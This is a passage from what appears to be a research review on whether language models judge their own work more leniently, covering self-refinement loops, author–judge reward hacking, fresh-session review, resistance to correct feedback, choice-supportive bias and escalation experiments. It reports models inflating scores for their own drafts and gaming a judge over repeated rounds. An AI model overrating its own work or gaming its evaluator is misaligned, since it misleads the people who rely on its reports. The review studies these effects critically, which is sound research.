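| Own wording, rejected answer | Favoured | Not favoured | Not favoured |
| Disguised, chosen answer | Not favoured | Favoured | Not favoured |
| Disguised, rejected answer | Not favoured | Not favoured | Not favoured |

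The most informative argument is the one that supports the answer the judge rejected but is in the judge's own wording. A judge that favours whatever it recognises should rate this text highly, whereas one committed to its choice has no reason to favour it and might even be stricter. The researchers would also have to match the arguments for quality, using ratings from before the judge chose, and include texts by other models with equally low perplexity to separate recognition from familiarity.

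Researchers could then repeat the ratings in a fresh context that omits the choice. A preference for the chosen answer should disappear if it came from commitment, but remain if it came from favouring wording the model recognises. Its disappearance would not prove commitment, though, because continuation consistency predicts the same result.

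## Repeated self-refinement and review in a fresh session

In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, repeating the cycle for a set number of rounds or until the draft stops improving. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the method presumably works because fixing errors in a solution is easier than writing a perfect one in a single attempt. If a model went easier on its own errors, the method would be less effective, and the leniency might build up from round to round.

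### Self-bias over ten rounds

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically measure how a model's assessment of its own work changes during repeated self-refinement. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA 2, Mixtral and DeepSeek on three tasks: translating 100 sentences from each of four languages into English, writing a text that used about 30 given concepts, and solving 100 mathematics problems. Each model scored its own drafts, and a revision was kept only if the model scored it higher than the previous draft.

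Their first statistic is the average amount by which a model overrates its drafts. The second, distance skewness, measures how lopsided the errors are around zero:

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

Here xᵢ is the model's score minus the true score for draft i, and the sums run over all pairs of drafts, including each draft paired with itself. Skewness is 0 if overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 if the model is wrong by the same amount in the same direction every time. In an invented example, a model misjudges four drafts by +3, −1, −1 and −1, so the bias is 0 but the skewness is 1 − 24/36, or 0.33. Some rounds later, its errors are +6, +4, +2 and 0, so the bias is 3 and the skewness is 1 − 40/96, or 0.58.

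Translations lost one point for a minor error and five for a major one, on a scale from −25 to 0. The true scores mostly came from an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. As a check, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from the first drafts and from the tenth round.

| Model | Bias, first draft | Bias, tenth round | Skewness, first draft | Skewness, tenth round |
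|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The student's scores did not measurably improve over the ten rounds, so the bias grew mainly because the models gave themselves higher scores. In one case, the reference translation was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote about four rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions later, it had changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated", and its own score had risen from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

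These statistics compare a model's scores only with the truth, so a judge that was equally lenient towards everyone's work would show the same bias. Bias can also rise without the judge becoming more lenient. On the concept task, GPT-4 had a higher bias than GPT-3.5 in the early rounds because its drafts were better. They were missing only one or two concepts, which were harder to spot than the many gaps in GPT-3.5's drafts.

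Xu and colleagues came closer to comparing authors when they had three models score 100 translations from a separate translation system, paraphrase them, and score the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the originals, and all three models' bias rose for their own paraphrases. The researchers conclude that models favour their own style, but attribute most of the rise to a loss of quality that the models scored as an improvement. A model that couldn't detect this loss in its own paraphrase would have missed it in another model's too. Having each model score the others' paraphrases would have shown whether it scored its own more leniently.

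Larger models and better feedback both reduced the bias. In the LLaMA 2 family, the 70-billion-parameter model's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the two smaller models kept growing. When a separate model with access to the reference translation gave the feedback, the translations of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved steadily. The feedback specified each error's location, type and severity, but not how to fix it. In the example about the mice, GPT-4's human score rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. The lower bias in this condition is the separate model's bias, because that model was now giving the scores. But the better translations show that the models would abandon their wording once the feedback identified what was wrong with it.

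Newer models have replaced all six, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the two statistics on current ones. A 2026 survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, still cites Xu and colleagues for self-bias in refinement. The nearest follow-up, *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Calibration in Self-Improving Large Language Models* (Huang, Li and Liu, 2025), found that models grew steadily more overconfident as they revised. *RefineBench* (2025), which includes newer reasoning models, reports that most models stopped refining after three or four turns, although even the best passed fewer than 32% of the tasks after five. The models may have stopped early because they overrated their own work or because they couldn't find anything more to fix.

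### How the gap can widen without a motive

Suppose a critic overrates fluent prose. Its score is then the true quality plus a bonus for fluency:

self-score = true quality + b × fluency

If each revision adds one unit of fluency but loses enough accuracy to cancel the gain, true quality stays the same while the self-score rises by b. After ten rounds, the gap between the two has grown by 10b, even though the critic has applied the same standard throughout. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in the Yoruba translations, where automatic measures of fluency and understandability rose steadily while accuracy did not.

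Chance errors in scoring add to the gap, because the loop keeps whichever draft scores higher. If an unbiased critic's scores are equally likely to be two points too high or two points too low, its average error on a single draft is zero. But if it scores two equally good drafts and keeps the one with the higher score, it overrates that draft by two points three times in four and underrates it by two points otherwise, so the average error is +1. With four such drafts, the average error is +1.75.

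Xu and colleagues saw growth of this kind in an experiment without any revision, where the models had no earlier draft to favor. Three open models each wrote several translations of the same Yoruba sentence and picked the one they scored highest. As the number of candidates rose from one to 32, the bias of the chosen translation rose from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 8.8 to 20.9 for the smallest LLaMA 2 model.

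In Xu and colleagues' loop, the model saw only the latest draft or the latest feedback at each step, and the prompt did not indicate which round it was in. The model therefore had no record of how much work it had invested, which it would need if the gap came from commitment that grew with investment. The models also kept replacing their drafts and rating the replacements higher, whereas a committed model should be reluctant to replace its draft.

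History matters in some self-refinement loops. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model act as author and another as judge. Over five rounds, the pair revised 23 human-written college application essays. Three human readers per essay scored every version by the same criteria as the judge. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which GPT-3.5 and the readers agreed that the essays kept improving.

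Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier dialogue, gave scores close to the readers'. The judge in the loop could see its own advice and the author's edits in response, and may have taken the edits as evidence of progress.

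The judge might also have been committed to its advice, but another test makes this less likely. Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could each see. The gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds but not statistically significant when the numbers differed, even when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one. A judge committed to its advice should have inflated its scores in that case too, though with 23 essays in each setting the test could have missed a moderate gap. The judge is even less likely to have favored the essays as its own writing, since they began as human work and it was not told that a language model was editing them.

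### Reviewing in the producing session or a new one

If the history of producing a text distorts the review, a new session should help. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions, giving 360 reviews in total. A program matched the findings to the 150 planted errors. In the table, precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and F1 combines precision with the share of planted errors caught.

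| Review | Errors caught | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Producing session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Producing session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A single review caught slightly more errors in the session that produced the work than in a new session, but the difference in F1 was not significant (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new session. Song later withdrew that claim, partly because it rested on the first of the three runs. Song also excluded one run from the original session because its records looked unreliable, with most of its findings appearing word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

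The advantage of a new session over a second review in the old one remains significant (p = 0.004). In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) included the second review to control for repetition but changed the instructions, asking the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. The second review would therefore tend to leave out errors the model had found the first time, which could lower its score even if the model was not reluctant to criticise.

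A better control for repetition is to review the text twice in new sessions. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, did this with the same 30 texts and pooled the findings of both reviews. The share of errors caught rose from 53% to 62%, but false alarms per text rose from 5.2 to 9.7, and F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.26. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because the matching program was different. They show that a second review can add more false alarms than correct findings even when there is no conversation history to bias the reviewer.

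The comparison between sessions is also a weak test of authorship. Song's logs indicate that the model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the producing session had not made them. The review prompt, as specified, pasted the faulty text into the user's message even in the producing session, so the model may have seen the errors as part of a user's text in every condition. Song did not record the prompts the model actually received. The reviews in the producing session were also in Korean, while most of those in new sessions were in English, and the matching program searched for Korean keywords.

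Changing the session made little difference to which errors the model found. In Song's comparison of individual reviews, a review from the producing session and one from a new session shared 59.9% of the errors that either had caught. Two reviews from new sessions shared 52.2%, so reviewing in a different session from the producing one did not lower the overlap. Claude's reviews overlapped less with those of other companies' models, at 37–46%. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Still, the high overlap between Claude's own reviews is consistent with a shared blind spot.

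### Resistance to correct feedback

A model may also fail to improve because it can't use good criticism. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, up to ten chances to correct their answers on nine sets of problems. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and a worked solution where one existed, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. All the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On competition mathematics, the best ones remained 15–25% short of that level.

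The researchers had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, left unsolved on four of the sets. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude did not incorporate it. This label covers models that tried and failed to correct their answers as well as models that stubbornly kept them. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same wrong option. But in more than 95% of cases, they said that they understood the feedback and were willing to change their answer. When the task was to multiply using unfamiliar rules based on hexadecimal numbers, no model scored above 20% even after ten rounds, which looks like a capability limit.

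Confidence may explain part of the resistance. Jiang and colleagues report that models gained less from feedback when their repeated answers to a question had the same meaning. A simpler measure of confidence, the average probability of the words in the first answer, did not predict resistance on multiplication problems. High confidence in an answer is some reason to resist a correction, whoever gave the answer first.

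The resistance did not depend on the wrong answer appearing in the model's own turn. The standard prompt put the earlier attempts and the feedback into a single message, and the results hardly changed when the attempts appeared as the user's turns and the feedback as the assistant's. However, the wrong answers were always the model's own, and the standard prompt labeled them as a previous model response. Testing whether authorship adds to the resistance would require giving a model another solver's wrong answer with the same feedback, and matching the answers for how likely the model was to give them itself.

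Feedback also works more often than the term "friction" implies. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 89% of the problems in real conversations with the user's feedback and 70% without it. A small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without. These results agree with the earlier finding that models accepted most verified fixes to their own drafts. They also suggest that the small model was limited mainly by capability, since it left nearly half of the problems unresolved even after the user pointed them out.

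## Experiments that vary whether the model has already chosen

Jiang and colleagues tested resistance to feedback only in models that had already answered. Several other experiments vary whether a model has a record of an earlier choice, by hiding its earlier answer from it, ordering it to take a side instead of letting it choose, or having it inherit someone else's decision.

### Hidden and visible first answers

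In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They recorded each model's answer and confidence, then asked the question again with advice attributed to another model. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out, and the prompt listed the adviser's accuracy as between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could pair any advice with any question.

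Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Three other models showed the same pattern. A fifth, a small DeepSeek model, did not follow advice at all, so the researchers did not analyze it further.

| Model | Fewer changes when the answer was visible | Changed after contrary advice, answer hidden | Changed after contrary advice, answer visible |
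|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Some of this gap has little to do with resistance. With the advice blanked out, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. A model that cannot see its first answer answers the question again with some randomness, and any difference counts as a change of mind.

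The confidence analysis is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model produces. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two options. When the second prompt contained neither advice nor the first answer, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its original choice was almost exactly what it should have been. When the first answer was visible, confidence was 21 percentage points too high, although seeing that answer added no information about the city.

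Kumaran and colleagues, who later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. They suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. This explanation doesn't require a motive, because a model that can no longer access its reasons could sensibly give its earlier conclusion some weight, though perhaps not this much.

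Most of these results measure persistence rather than error detection, because they count keeping a right answer the same as keeping a wrong one. The exception is a control in which Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. The researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one and left it visible. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own right answers in 8.8%, so it was not just copying what it saw. It kept about a quarter of these easy errors, but this doesn't show that it goes easier on its own errors, because these were planted, the figure averages over all kinds of advice, and no condition presented the same wrong answers as another model's.

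### The same answer attributed to another model

In another control, which comes close to an authorship swap, Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt that attributed the model's original answer to a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. They conclude that the model is biased towards an answer only when the answer is its own.

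The new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. Gemma seems to have given the other model's answer no weight, which is reasonable when a source's reliability is unknown. However, it readily followed advice when the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy. A fairer control would give the same accuracy for both authors, for example by telling Gemma that it and the other model each answer about 76% of such questions correctly.

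The control counts against an explanation based on chat role alone. The researchers describe changing only the second user message, so the answer apparently stayed in the model's own turn while its stated author changed. The control doesn't rule out continuation consistency, because the new prompt attributes the earlier turn to someone else.

### Too much weight on contrary advice

A model that protected its answer should discount advice against it. Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the models with an ideal observer, who updates confidence by Bayes' rule. If *p* is the initial confidence and *a* is the adviser's accuracy, confidence after contrary advice should be:

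new confidence = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

A model that is 75% confident and receives a contrary answer from an adviser with 70% accuracy should become 56% confident and keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, confidence would fall to about 27% and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with the first answer moved confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. The ratios for contrary advice were 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

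The models also followed worthless advice. An adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions does no better than chance, so its answer shouldn't affect the model's choice. But when Gemma 3 12B's own answer was hidden, it usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

Overreaction with the answer hidden is weak evidence against a defensive motive, because the model could not see a position to defend. The results with the answer visible are stronger evidence. After the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence that came from seeing the answer, Gemma 3 12B's confidence still moved twice as far as it should have. GPT-4o gave up its visible answer in 83.8% of trials with contrary advice, almost as often as when the answer was hidden.

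The results look more like a fixed boost to confidence in the visible answer than like motivated commitment. A defender of that idea could say that the models tend to protect their answers but have a stronger tendency, acquired in training, to defer to others. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the models too deferential. But a tendency that raises confidence without making the model more sceptical of contrary evidence does not fit the definition of motivated commitment.

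### Essays written by choice or on orders

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) borrowed a design from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's position, and they move further if they believe they chose to write it.

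In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution. The researchers then announced a separate task, asked for the model's "true perceptions" and had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Compared with the unrelated essays, essays in favour of Putin raised his average rating by 2.2 standard deviations, and those against him lowered it by 1.8.

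The second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice of essay. In the choice condition, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which kind to write, but that they already had more of one kind and the other would be more useful. In the no-choice condition, they told it to write one kind. The table gives average ratings in units of the standard deviation of all ratings in the study.

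| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and hostile conditions was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one. About three quarters of the effect therefore appeared even when the model had no choice, which Lehr and colleagues say is unusual in people. The additional effect of choice was statistically significant for both kinds of essay, although clearer for the favourable ones. Better essays do not seem to explain this additional effect, because it hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for another model's ratings of essay quality.

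Lehr and colleagues argue that the choice effect cannot come from a model's tendency to continue in the tone of earlier text, since that tendency should be the same whether or not the model was given a choice. The argument holds for tone, but not for other ways a model keeps its text consistent with what came before. A person who freely writes in praise of a politician is more likely to admire him than one who writes under orders, so a model that predicts human text well should produce a more favourable opinion for the willing author. The two requests also differed in more than the offer of a choice, because only one explained which essay the researchers needed.

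In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times with a new condition in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings shifted towards the essay's position whether the model or the user had written it. This seriously weakens the case for interpreting the first study as dissonance, but it does not challenge the choice effect, because the first study had no condition without a choice. Cummins and colleagues also go too far when they imply that a model cannot meaningfully distinguish its own text from a user's. Both are context, as they point out, but the context also includes markers that separate the speakers, and those markers had large effects in Tsui's experiments.

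In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the criticism.

The essay studies measure attitudes, such as ratings of a political leader, which can't be scored as correct or incorrect. So these studies cannot show whether arguing for a position makes a model worse at finding errors in its argument.

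### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment on this tendency for OpenAI's o4-mini. Playing a finance executive, the model gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. It then received five years of performance results for that division and split another $20 million between the two. In the control condition, a predecessor had made the first investment.

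| First investment made by | Later investment in that division, after poor results | Later investment in that division, after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

People in the original experiment invested most when they were responsible for a decision that had turned out badly, but the model invested least in that case. Motivated commitment and continuation consistency both predict more money for the model's own failing choice, so the result counts against both, at least in this setting. But the difference is small, and the conditions differed in more than responsibility. When the model had made the first investment, the prompt added that its job depended on sound judgment, which may have made it more cautious. The model also picked its own division from the financial records, whereas the predecessor's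 division was random.

Barkett and colleagues report strong escalation in two further studies, but neither had a matching control without a prior choice. When two copies of the model deliberated as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. The figures behind this comparison are inconsistent. The paper reports that one division received an average of 46.2% of the money in one group and 99.2% in the other, but 48.7% overall, which is impossible with groups of nearly equal size. The two group averages are also identical to the escalation rates, so they may be copying errors.

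In the other study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was facing a divorce and a child's tuition fees. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The model had made no earlier choice of its own, and the character had a financial reason to support the division, so a model that continued the character's story convincingly would also give it most of the budget.

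Mentioning past spending may be enough to make models escalate. According to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even where the expected value favoured stopping. If models favour continuing a project that somebody else paid for, escalation alone is not a sign that they are protecting their own decisions.

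Ratings of chosen options need a similar control. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) cites work by Zhuang and colleagues in which models invented details that favoured the option they had chosen and gave distorted evaluations of neutral features. Both results would be expected if a model were just continuing its text consistently, since a writer who has just picked an option usually goes on to speak well of it.

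### The missing experiment

None of these studies has a model look for a mistake in reasoning that it produced and chose to stand by. An experiment that did so would have to separately vary who wrote the reasoning, whether the model had already chosen to stand by it, and the penalty for admitting an error.

An experimenter can vary whether a language model has made a choice only by changing the text that records it, for instance by changing whether the request offered an alternative. Apart from chance in sampling, the model's next words depend on the text before them. If the experimenter types in exactly the choice the model would have written, and no hidden reasoning is kept, the model behaves as it would have after making the choice itself. A person who made a choice, by contrast, has different memories from a person falsely told they made it.

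The model would first solve a set of problems twice. The experimenter would keep wrong solutions whose errors the model usually finds in a fresh context, so that a capability limit or a shared blind spot could not explain a later failure to find them. The experimenter would also add correct solutions as controls. The baseline detection rate should come from a new round of fresh-context reviews. The reviews used to select the errors would make it too high, because the model would have caught some of those errors partly by luck.

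Each solution would then appear in eight versions of a conversation:

- Author: the solution appears in the model's own turn, or a user's message presents it as another solver's.
- Choice: the author picked this solution over an alternative draft, or was told to submit it.
- Consequence: a reported error means that the answer will be withdrawn in favour of a rival's, or the answer will stand and the review will only be used to study common mistakes.

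In every version, the model would then have to say whether the solution contained an error and where. The prospect of withdrawal might make any careful reviewer demand more proof, but it would also apply to the other solver's answer, so this general caution would cancel out in the comparison. The experiments would test whether the difference between how the model judges its own work and another solver's grows when the model has already chosen an answer and when admitting an error has worse consequences.

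| Explanation | Does choice widen the gap? | Does a cost for admitting the error widen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Habit tied to the model's own turn | No | No |
| Choice taken as evidence of quality | Possibly, if the model trusts its own judgment more | No |
| Continuation consistency | Yes | Yes, if writers with more to lose usually defend themselves harder |
| Motivated commitment | Yes | Yes |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap, the experiment would need roughly 800 independent judgments of wrong solutions for each of the four detection rates. This assumes the model catches about half of the errors. Repeated judgments of the same solution would add less information than judgments of different solutions.

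To separate motivated commitment from continuation consistency, the experimenter could repeat the design with a fictional character, like the accountant in the earlier example. The model would write the character's solution, decision to submit it and later review, with the same consequences for the character. If the gap widened only for the model's own answers, continuation consistency alone would not explain the result.
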